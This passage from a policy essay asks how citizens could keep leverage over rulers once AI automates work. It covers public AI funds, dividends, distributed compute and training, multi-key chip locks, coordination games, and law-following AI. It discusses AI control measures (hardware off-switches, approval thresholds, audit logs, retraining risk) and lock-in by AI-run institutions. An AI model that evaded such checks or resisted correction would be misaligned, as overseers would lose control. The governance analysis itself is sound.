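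Legislators soon began to set the amount themselves. In 2023 and 2024, they put three quarters of the fund's transfer to the state into public services and a quarter into dividends, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, which the Juneau Independent describes as the lowest ever after inflation. In 2026 it was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Keithley estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the formula would have produced about $3,900. He campaigns for larger dividends, but his estimate can be checked because the formula and the fund's income are public.

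The fund is transferring $4 billion to the state for the current budget year, or about $6,500 per dividend recipient. The $1,000 dividend uses only about 15 per cent of that. Alaska has no state income tax, and the fund now supplies most of the revenue that legislators are free to allocate. To restore the full dividend, they would have to cut services or introduce new taxes.

Even the principal is not completely safe. The legislature appropriated nothing to protect it from inflation in the year to June 2026, so the corporation added nothing to it from the fund's earnings. At 3 per cent inflation, $59.4 billion loses about $1.8 billion in purchasing power a year, although the fund's investments may rise enough in price to offset this.

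Alaska's politicians have never abolished the dividend or spent the fund's principal, and voters would probably have punished them if they had tried. But they have cut the dividend far below what the formula would give. Making a payment hard to abolish may therefore keep it going without protecting its size. In the earlier example, a ruler who would lose too much by abolishing a payment of 10 a year might still reduce it to 3.

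### Norway's spending rule

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest oil revenue. The fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen by Zuckerman's figures. Norwegians receive no personal dividend, because withdrawals go into the state budget. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and have used 3 per cent since 2017, which comes to about $11,700 per person each year. They may spend more in a recession.

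The guideline is not in the constitution, and a parliamentary majority could drop it. Norwegian governments have broadly kept to it anyway, which shows that politicians can leave a huge sum alone for decades without strong legal barriers. But Norwegians can vote out a government that overspends, and their government still needs their work.

The fund also differs from Sanders's plan in that it holds mostly small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so one industry's collapse would not ruin it. The People's Policy Project concedes that Sanders's plan is closer to the Norwegian state's separate holdings, such as its 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor.

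### Whether a fund would strengthen the state

The economist Dean Baker thinks public ownership would give a president more power to abuse. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he accuses Trump of already using the government to enrich his family and to make companies suppress criticism.

The People's Policy Project replies that Trump put pressure on the broadcaster CBS and shut down Anthropic's Fable model even though the government owned no part of either company. He has done much less with businesses the government owns. His most notable intervention at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, was to stop it from outsourcing some technology jobs. At U.S. Steel, he used a special government share to keep a plant open.

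This is a fair reply to the claim that private ownership keeps a president out of companies. It is less reassuring about AI, because a president who has little to gain from running a power company could gain a great deal from having directors inside every company that makes the machines replacing soldiers and police. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when the commission's directors would all have the same official goals.

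Other critics expect the companies to influence the government. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government whose fund profits from AI would want looser rules and faster adoption. The People's Policy Project says critics contradict themselves when they accuse the state of both controlling companies too much and regulating them too little, and that the result depends on what officials want. But both complaints could be true, because an official could use the fund's votes to make a company obey him while letting it treat workers and customers badly, since its profits pay for his budget.

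Citizens would also stand to lose money from slower automation if their payments depended on AI profits. That could weaken public support for delay and so shorten the time during which rulers still depend on citizens.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies could also make the government less dependent on its citizens. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in 2025, mostly from wages. A payout of $350 billion from the fund would add only about 7 per cent to that, but if the AI companies grew tenfold, the payout would be $3.5 trillion, or two thirds of 2025 revenue. The United States would then be more like an oil state, whose government relies less on taxing its people's work. Universal basic capital would reduce this danger by sending dividends straight to citizens, though the government could still tax those dividends heavily.

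Supporters reply that somebody will control these companies in any case. The scholars who proposed the tax, writing for the LPE Project, want the public to have a voice inside the companies. The People's Policy Project adds that a shareholder can act at once, while new regulations can take years. Both arguments are strongest while elections still decide who runs the fund.

### Courts, new companies and old landowners

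Shares are useful to their owners only if courts and company registers recognize them. Sanders's bill would override company charters and halve existing owners' stakes, which shows how much power a legislature has over shares. A later Congress could repeal the law with an ordinary majority and sell the fund's shares to the president's friends.

Citizens who held their own shares would have a better legal claim. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, whereas Alaskans had no right to the dividend they lost. But a ruler who controlled the courts could refuse compensation.

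Owners can also fall behind without losing any of their assets. Suppose the public and private investors each start with assets worth $100 that earn 10 per cent a year. The public spends half of its return on living costs, while the investors reinvest all of theirs. After 20 years the public has $265 and the investors have $673. The public's income has more than doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to 28 per cent.

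Similarly, land protected British landowners' incomes much better than their political power. In 1800 they owned most of the country's main productive asset and dominated both houses of Parliament. Industrialists then built new fortunes in mills and railways, and from the 1870s cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws, but many landed families stayed rich for generations.

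Sanders's bill would deal with part of this problem. The fund would keep its half of each company when the company issued new shares, and it would get half of any new AI company that passed $200 million in sales. But founders could start their companies abroad. The Hoover Institution also warns that policies like this may discourage investment, because AI, unlike oil, depends on continued innovation. The fund's directors would also have to stop private owners from stripping the companies of assets, something Czech and Russian investment funds mostly failed to do.

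### Public AI instead of public shares

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax AI companies and spend public money on an alternative to their products. A public institution would build AI models that anyone could use, and private companies would have to match them or lose customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities that runs on public supercomputers. They admit it does not seriously compete with the leading models, but they rate it far better on transparency and compliance with EU rules.

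Baker also prefers other measures. According to Common Dreams, he recommends higher corporate taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks.

Unlike shares, taxes don't give the state a stake in AI companies' share prices, though a government that relied on the revenue would still want AI profits to grow. A later government could also easily cut the taxes, as the fall in top tax rates after the world wars showed. A public AI model would be harder to take away than taxes or shares if its developers published it for anyone to download, as the Swiss did. A ruler could stop funding new versions but could not easily recover every copy of the old one. People would still need computers to run it, and an old model might not be much use against newer ones.

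### Income and power

During the window, a regular payment would also give citizens some leverage, because people with another source of income can afford to strike for longer. A payment of $1,000 a year would not help much, since a typical full-time US worker earns more than that in a week. The $11,700 per person that Norway's rule allows would help considerably if it went to households.

After full automation, a payment would support people only as long as someone else kept sending it. Votes attached to shares might do more, because shareholders could elect directors who refused to sell a ruler machines for putting down protests. But the ruler might buy the machines elsewhere, or use emergency powers to order the company to supply them. If the directors still refused, the ruler could send police to take over the data centre, and the shareholders would have no way to stop the machines.

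## Physical control of compute by many holders

Shareholders can vote against selling machines to a ruler but cannot turn the machines off, so some writers would give citizens compute itself or a way to stop it. These plans tend to mix up four things: who owns the chips, where they are located, who can use them and who can stop them.

Different parties can own, use and shut down the chips in a single building. In 2025 Epoch AI recorded plans for a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle would lease and pass on to Microsoft, which would rent the computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI would use the chips, but Oracle's engineers, the electricity company or the federal government could shut them down. A citizen with Oracle shares would own a small part of the business but couldn't use or shut down any of the chips.

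### A strike with machines

Trammell and Ho describe the most direct form of control, in which the government would make each citizen the legal owner of some valuable equipment and give her a device to direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Once robots did all the work, people could switch off machines much as workers now withhold labour. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that destruction devices in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. They use the example mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

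In Restrepo's fully automated economy, a strike by people would have almost no effect, but citizens who controlled half the compute could halve output by switching it off.

This is still less than workers could do in the earlier example of 100 indispensable tasks, where a complete strike stopped everything, because one chip can usually do another's work. A ruler who lost half the chips could give the police and the power grid priority for the rest and leave everyone else with less than they need.

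There are too few AI chips for every citizen to keep one at home. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or about one for every 480 people. With an equal share, a town of 50,000 would have roughly 100. Towns, unions or cooperatives would therefore have to hold the chips, and citizens would depend on whoever ran the machine room.

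### Who holds compute now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips, and a separate Epoch AI comparison estimates ownership over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates who uses the chips.

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone about 25 per cent, all Chinese companies just over 5 per cent |
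| Where do they stand? | United States about three quarters of the capacity in large clusters in May 2025, China 15 per cent |
| Who uses them? | In millions of H100-equivalents, December 2025: OpenAI 1.7, Google DeepMind 1.6, Anthropic 1.2, Meta's AI lab 1.0, SpaceXAI 0.6 |
| Who can stop them? | No comparable estimate |

Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, universities and governments, owned the remaining quarter or so. The figures for use are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that they and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking over the best-known AI companies would not give a government most of the chips.

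Estimates of China's share differ because they count different things. The 15 per cent figure covers large clusters in China, whoever owns them, while the 5 per cent figure covers chips owned by Chinese companies anywhere, excluding smuggled ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures electrical power and gets about 11 per cent, presumably because the chips in China need more electricity for the same work.

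Manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, whereas iron later armed whole armies and spread power more widely. On current figures, AI chips look much more like bronze than iron.

### Public data centres and downloaded models

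Governments could spread compute among states by building their own data centres. Europe 2031 lists plans for several gigawatts each in the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, and projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 per cent of compute by the end of the decade. This does not help citizens whose ruler controls the new data centres. Regional or city governments that answer to their own voters would be better holders, because a ruler would have to take over each one.

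Public projects also depend on continued funding, which a donor or legislature can decline to renew. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that researchers are building in public, with every experiment and training log open to view. By a rough calculation, the run needs about five times as much computation as the largest community run over the internet, but about 200 times less than xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the chips.

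People can also run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The largest ones don't fit on an ordinary laptop, but people can pool machines. Belshaw and Watson plan to run one model across a roomful of computers that the participants already use (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, 2026).

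Citizens who ran AI models on their own hardware could use them without a company's permission, at least until they wanted a newer model. These local models could help people organize, but they could not replace a strike because they would not let anyone stop the ruler's machines.

### Training across many sites

Most large training runs use thousands of chips in one place because the chips exchange results constantly over very fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a while, then the sites combine their changes and all continue training from the combined model.

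*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest community training run among these projects. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. The model has 72 billion parameters and scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. Anyone could join, but a contributor was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost far more than most households could afford. Each round used the work of only 17 contributors on average.

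*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a training run that came closer to including ordinary people. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 63 per cent of a data centre's efficiency. The system split the model into seven slices and each participant held only one, so none had the whole model.

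This arrangement could give holders some leverage. If everyone with the third slice refused to run it, the other six slices would be useless. But Pluralis, the company behind the run, operated the services that admitted participants and saved copies of the model's progress, so it could probably have recruited replacements, and the run continued through 607 departures.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will gather enough hardware this decade. These runs also lose efficiency as they grow, and one with 10,000 participants might need six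 times as much computation as a run in a single data centre.

Large companies can use the same methods across their own sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers divided training among groups of chips that don't wait for one another. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent breakdowns, a single group spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for 16 groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method has been used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions without losing quality.

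An AI system that keeps training when one site breaks down will also keep training when that site's owners switch it off as a form of strike. Spreading the hardware across sites gives citizens leverage only if different people control the sites and enough of them act together.

### Chips that need several approvals

Another approach leaves the chips in place and divides control over their use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which a large training run could start only after several parties sign a request with their own cryptographic keys.

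Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small locks into each chip. Every lock holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and it blocks some essential function if the allowance runs out before an outside authorizer renews it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to use the authorizing keys together, so that a single theft would not unlock the chips. He also suggests making each renewal last for days, so that the chips can keep working if a network fails.

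Suppose five bodies hold keys, perhaps a regulator, a court, a union federation, an association of cities and a foreign government. If the chips need four approvals to run, a ruler has to win over or capture four bodies, and any two can stop the chips by refusing. If three approvals are enough, he needs only three bodies, and it takes three refusals to stop the chips. A higher threshold protects citizens better, but it also makes an accidental or malicious shutdown more likely.

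A ruler who seized a data centre could not keep using it by force alone, because its chips would stop working within days unless the key holders cooperated. Petrie mentions regulators or treaty partners as possible authorizers, but doesn't discuss giving keys to citizens' organizations.

Nobody has built a working version of Petrie's locks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists on-chip metering, the category that includes them, among mechanisms that still need research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use. If chip makers started now, most chips would have locks between 2032 and 2034. In the earlier illustration, the window closed around 2032 or 2052, depending on the forecast, so the locks would arrive too late under the first forecast and well in time under the second. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled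 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate supervising processor in a tamper-proof case, but that would also need new hardware.

Ansari also warns that locks are feasible only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period is ending. It may last longer than he fears. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this percentage could fall further.

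### Why a one-time distribution fades

Suppose citizens receive 50 of the 100 units of compute that exist, and get no more. If the total doubles every year, their 50 units will soon matter very little.

| Year | Total compute | Citizens' share if they keep 50 units | New units they would need that year to keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | |
| 1 | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 12.5% | 100 |
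| 3 | 800 | 6.25% | 200 |

If citizens start with half of the world's computing capacity and their holdings stay fixed while the total doubles each year, their share after n years is 0.5 ÷ 2ⁿ. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has actually grown faster, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, citizens would have about 15 per cent after one year and 1.4 per cent after three.

To keep half of all chips, citizens would have to receive half of the new ones every year. The first handover matters little, because even if citizens started with none, receiving half of the 700 units added over the three years would give them 350 of 800 units, or 44 per cent. Giving them half of new chips would take no existing chips from anyone and would replace citizens' chips as they wore out.

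Putting compute under the physical control of many holders would be expensive. By You's estimate, AI investment is nearly $1 trillion a year. Half of that is about a tenth of what the US federal government collected in 2025. If companies had to hand over the chips for nothing, they would presumably build fewer.

A rule that citizens keep receiving new compute is also a promise, so the commitment problem returns. The ruler could delay deliveries without confiscating anything, and with compute doubling yearly, citizens' share would fall from a half to a quarter in 12 months. Citizens could still threaten to switch off many machines, which would leave them better placed than people waiting for a cash payment, but they would have to act almost at once. Approval rights avoid this problem as long as every new chip has the locks, since the number of locked chips then grows with the total.

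### Costs, coordination and danger

Large sites are cheaper to run, and companies keep building bigger ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Many holders could save money by owning separate racks in one building, but a ruler could then seize all their racks by raiding that building. The cost of spreading out may fall, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that companies may split their largest runs among regions for that reason.

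Seizure is a harder problem because the police can find a data centre, which is large, hot and connected to a power line. Human officers might refuse to storm a town's machine room, but machines would presumably go in when ordered. People abroad who held the keys to unlock the chips would be safer than people guarding a building, though a ruler could threaten their relatives or stockpile unlocked chips before breaking the agreement.

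Scattered owners might also fail to act together, since each would lose income by switching off their equipment. If citizens held half of all compute and 30 per cent of them joined in, about the rate at which small investors vote their shares, the economy would lose 15 per cent of its compute. If citizens had gone three years without new chips, the same level of participation would remove less than 2 per cent. Elected local bodies could decide for everyone, but they would then be the obvious targets for bribery.

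Even a well-organized shutdown could hurt citizens more than the ruler. In an automated economy, compute would run hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries, and the ruler would probably have backup generators. Citizens could exempt vital services, but the ruler would claim that policing is one. A switch that reduced capacity by a few per cent a day might work better, because services would have time to adjust and citizens could carry out the threat with less harm to themselves.

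Wide access would also help criminals. People can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports concern that training over scattered machines would make it harder for governments to see who can build dangerous models. This is a serious objection to letting everyone use powerful AI, but a weaker one to letting many people stop it. Nobody can design a pathogen with a key that can only halt a chip. A keyholder could still blackmail others by threatening to halt chips, which is a reason to require more than one keyholder to refuse before a chip stops.

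### Whether governments would allow it

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that modern states will lock down advanced AI whatever anyone else prefers. He says states have absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, from tanks to supercomputers. Encryption was an exception because it was too elusive to control. AI is much easier to control because it needs huge data centres, heavy investment and official goodwill. A government with the best AI could also use it to monitor chip production and everyone else's computing, which might make the lockdown permanent.

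His evidence includes several US interventions in 2026. The government stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to its restricted hacking model, told OpenAI to hold back a release, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market temporarily. These cases show how quickly officials can restrict the use of a model. They involved a few companies that chose to comply, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if thousands of towns held chips.

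Leicht dislikes this prospect but doubts that anyone can stop it directly. He would divide the control by keeping civilian agencies involved alongside the intelligence services, passing a law soon so that Congress has a say, and building up independent evaluators who know more than the government does. He concedes that none of this would restrain a government determined to get its way.

If he is right, downloaded models and community training runs are in the most danger, because security officials have the strongest case against them. Chips that need approval might survive, since officials worried about theft would want them too, but those officials would also want to hold all the keys. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer permanently builds the means of checking approvals into each chip. If the first such chips accepted only a government's key, citizens could get a say over them later only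 if that government agreed to share the key.

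## Safeguards that reinforce themselves compared with rules on paper

Whether citizens hold votes, shares or keys to chips, they need a rule against rulers taking these away and somebody to enforce it. In February 1788, while the American states were deciding whether to adopt the US Constitution, James Madison warned in *Federalist No. 48* against trusting "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only in a document. One of his examples was Pennsylvania, where an official council found that the legislature had violated the constitutional right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

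Madison wanted to divide power among officials who would each have reasons to resist the others. But Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that if a powerful majority can ignore a rule about rights, it can presumably also ignore a rule about which officials hold which powers. Any safeguard therefore needs people who gain by upholding it.

### How a written rule can enforce itself

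Suppose a ruler cites an emergency to postpone an election by a year. Many citizens may object, but each will take risks only if she expects others to join her, and some will think the delay sensible. If the constitution fixes the date and allows no exceptions, citizens have much less to argue about, because everyone can see the breach and knows that everyone else can see it.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Rulers respect limits out of self-interest if they expect citizens to resist a breach together. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to a version of Weingast's game with a ruler and two groups, A and B. If the ruler respects both groups and they accept his rule, he gets 6 and each group gets 8.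 If he takes from both, the payoffs are as follows, in the order ruler, A, B.

| | B submits | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A submits | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 2, 1 |
| A resists | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

Resisting the ruler lowers a group's payoff by 1 and works only if both groups, A and B, do it. If A expects B to resist, A gets 7 by resisting and 2 by submitting. B faces the same choice, so if each expects the other to resist, both do, and the ruler gets nothing. If each expects the other to submit, both submit, because resisting alone would bring 1 instead of 2, and the ruler gets 12. Both outcomes are stable. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects of the other, and a clear written rule can change those expectations.

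A cleverer ruler takes only from A and gives B part of the proceeds. He then gets 8, A gets 2 and B gets 9. B would get only 7 if both groups resisted, so B submits, and A gains nothing by resisting alone. A clear rule doesn't solve this problem if the players meet only once.

If they meet every year, B may help A now to have A's help later. With the discounting in the earlier examples, B would give up 2 this year to avoid losing 6 in every later year, a loss worth 54. But B might expect the ruler to keep favouring it, which would bring it 9 a year, more than the 8 it gets when he respects everyone. Something similar may have happened when Alaska's legislators cut the dividend, because many residents gained from the services the money paid for and so had a reason not to object.

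Cason and Mui had volunteers play the game for money. When players met only once and could not communicate, rulers wronged at least one group in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. This fell to 75.3 per cent when the two groups could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist. When the same players stayed together for an uncertain number of rounds, messages reduced the figure from 87.9 to 53.2 per cent. When a ruler wronged one group, both groups resisted in about half to two thirds of cases if both had said they would, and in less than 4 per cent if only the victim had.

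Rulers also retaliated against favoured players who resisted, making them the next victims. Favoured players resisted significantly more often when the ruler could not identify them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), rulers who could read the groups' messages used them to choose targets. The stakes were small and the experiments did not test a written rule, but the results suggest that even people who agree on what counts as a breach may not resist under close surveillance.

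### When resistance no longer hurts the ruler

The risk of getting 0 if both groups resist deters the ruler. He gets 12 if he takes from both and they don't resist together, or 6 if he respects them, so he holds back if he thinks the chance of joint resistance is above a half. If automation lets him keep 3 even when everyone resists, citizens deter him only if he thinks that chance is above two thirds. If he can keep more than 6, he takes from them even when he is certain that they will resist.

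Once resistance cannot make the ruler back down, the citizens' payoffs of 7 also fall to 1, because each group suffers the harm of resisting and recovers nothing. Each group then does better by submitting, whatever the other does. The constitution would still set the election date, and everyone might agree that the ruler had violated it.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, similarly argue that law in general works largely by coordinating ordinary people, who punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or damaging their reputations. If they are right, automation threatens law as a whole, not just constitutional clauses, because a ruler who needs no cooperation loses little when people withdraw it.

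### Programmes that create their own defenders

A self-reinforcing safeguard gains more people or resources to defend it as it operates. Political scientists call the wider process policy feedback, in which a policy changes the politics that will later decide its future.

Their standard example is Social Security, the US public pension, which began monthly payments in 1940. Andrea Campbell traced its political effects in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). In the early 1950s, older Americans were no more politically active than younger adults, and many were poor. As pensions grew, more of them could afford to retire, which gave them time for politics. They also had a common interest that parties and lobby groups could appeal to. By the 1990s they were among the most active citizens. Poorer people usually participate less in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners, who depended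 most on Social Security, were especially active in defending it.

In 1981 Ronald Reagan's government proposed sharp cuts to Social Security for people who retired early, and the Senate declared its opposition by 96 votes to 0. Two years later Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to 67, but only for people who were then about 45 or younger. The programme's defenders evidently protected current pensions better than future ones.

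Levinson notes that Social Security may have lasted simply because Americans kept supporting its purpose, and that support is hard to distinguish from support the programme itself created. Policy feedback can give a safeguard millions of willing defenders, but they would still need some way to hurt a ruler who ignored elections.

Chilton and Versteeg's *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) studied six political rights and argued that the rights to form unions and political parties lead to organizations with the motive and means to defend those rights. In data on 186 countries, they found that governments respected such rights more in practice where the constitution contained them, but found no such link for individual rights. Their blog post *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell* compares constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a repressive government but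 can't always stop it. However, a union might provide little protection once nobody needed its members' work.

Programmes can also create opponents. In 1988 Congress gave pensioners better cover for catastrophic medical costs and made better-off pensioners pay an extra tax for it. Many of them already had private cover, and the tax began before most of the benefits did. After furious protests, Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

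Other programmes discourage the people who would defend them. In the 1990s the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed people who received AFDC, cash welfare for poor families. Their dealings with caseworkers had taught them that speaking up was pointless, and they came to believe the same about government in general. Congress abolished AFDC in 1996. A benefit that required people to keep proving to an official that AI had taken their jobs could discourage them in the same way, while a dividend for everyone would be more like Social Security.

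Levinson adds that reform movements seldom stay mobilized for long, while the interest groups that lost can wait. In 1996, for example, Congress set out to wean farmers off subsidies, but within a few years it was sending them billions in emergency aid. Levinson thinks a climate law would last longer if it gave companies tradable emission permits, because permit owners would defend the scheme even if they cared nothing about the climate.

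### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

The experiments and the history suggest four questions to ask about any safeguard.

1. Who enforces it, and what do they lose if they let a breach pass?
2. Does enforcement need human labour that machines could replace?
3. What would it cost the ruler to reverse it?
4. Does it gain or lose strength over time?

Most existing safeguards are weakest where they rely on human labour. Courts, for example, depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Some recent proposals would therefore build limits into the AI systems that replace those officials.

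### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

To keep such refusals possible after automation, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers train AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. A human official may fear going to prison for obeying an illegal order, but an AI agent does not, so it could make an ideal henchman. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this training matters most for agents that exercise government power.

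In Weingast's game, machines that did not help a ruler break the rules would take the place of citizens who resist him. If his automated police would not help him cancel an election, he might gain nothing from trying, even if no citizen resisted.

However, law-following AI systems would obey whatever the law currently was. El Salvador's assembly abolished presidential term limits under the amendment rules then in force, and such a system might well have accepted the result. Judges chosen by the ruler could also declare his orders lawful. Forethought calls for more work on which laws these systems should follow and how they should decide whether an action would probably break one. It suggests that, at a minimum, governments could require systems not to help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that compliance would be hard to assess.

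Narrower limits would be easier to check. Forethought suggests capping how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorize its use, and confining weapons to set areas. Only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could rescind it at any time.

The most serious objection to all these limits is that whoever trains the machines can retrain them. South Korea's president would have had to win over many officers one by one, but a ruler who controlled the training could change one model and copy it to every machine. A few engineers might refuse to help, but AI could take over their work too.

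Private control of the training would not solve this. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, observes that an AI agent running on its owner's computer still answers to its vendor if the vendor can revise its permissions. Stanger also argues that a company that creates its own overseer decides what the overseer may review. In 2020 Facebook set up an Oversight Board for content decisions, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

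A better defence might be to require several independent bodies to approve each change to a government model, much as chips could require several approvals to run. Auditors could then check that the government was using the approved version. A ruler with enough time and engineers could still build another model, but doing so secretly would be harder while he still needed people who might object.

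### AI for courts, legislatures and the opposition

Courts and parliaments can't supervise an automated government if their staff must read millions of machine decisions by hand. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have training, technical experts and AI tools of their own. It would also require agencies to log their use of AI, and have automated systems report suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies. AI systems could be easier to audit than officials because they record their work as they do it. But government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies can't do the audits.

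The US executive already has a head start over the other branches in access to AI. Stanger describes a June 2026 order under which AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain advanced models, which the National Security Agency chooses through a classified process. For access to be equal, the other branches would need to get each new model at the same time as the executive. An opposition party would need its own right to these tools, because a ruler's party may control the legislature. Germany's constitution sets a precedent for such minority rights by letting a quarter of the Bundestag's members force it to open an inquiry.

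Legislators and judges have a selfish reason to defend their equal access to AI, since they would lose influence without it. But a court that uses AI to uncover an illegal order still needs somebody to obey its ruling. And machines that obey the law may provide little protection if only the executive can tell them what the law is. Equal access and law-following AI would therefore work much better together.

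| Safeguard | Who enforces it? | Human labour needed? | Cost of reversal | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written right alone | Courts, officials, citizens who resist | A great deal | High while resistance hurts the ruler | Gains or loses defenders, depending on its design |
| Law-following AI | The systems, plus whoever controls their training | Little after training, except for auditing | Low if the ruler controls training, higher if several bodies must approve | Spreads as government automates, but developers must rebuild it in each new model |
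| Equal AI access | Courts, legislators, opposition parties | Some | Moderate, since those who lose access will object | Shrinks unless each new model is included |
| Logs and audits | Oversight bodies and their AI tools | Little | Low where secrecy hides a gap in the logs | More useful as machines make more decisions |

### Preserving mistakes

A safeguard that did resist retraining could be too hard to change. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift as new judges and officials replace old ones. An AI-run institution could store exact copies of a system that understood its founders' intentions, consult those copies in disputes, and restore them if later versions changed. To last that long, it would also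 have to be powerful enough to defeat any challenger.

The early United States shows why it would be dangerous for machines to enforce a constitutional bargain exactly. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, think the clause that protects property against seizure by the federal government helped, because it lowered the stakes of losing political power. But that property included enslaved people, so machines that enforced the founders' bargain exactly might have protected slavery indefinitely. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* lists the ability to adapt among the conditions for a stable constitution.

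Expiry dates would make mistakes easier to fix. Stanger describes small, locally run AI systems that shut down after, say, three years unless the community's board renews them. Government systems could work the same way, with the legislature and courts deciding on renewal. But a ruler who controlled those bodies could let a good safeguard lapse.

### Whether to start with machines or text

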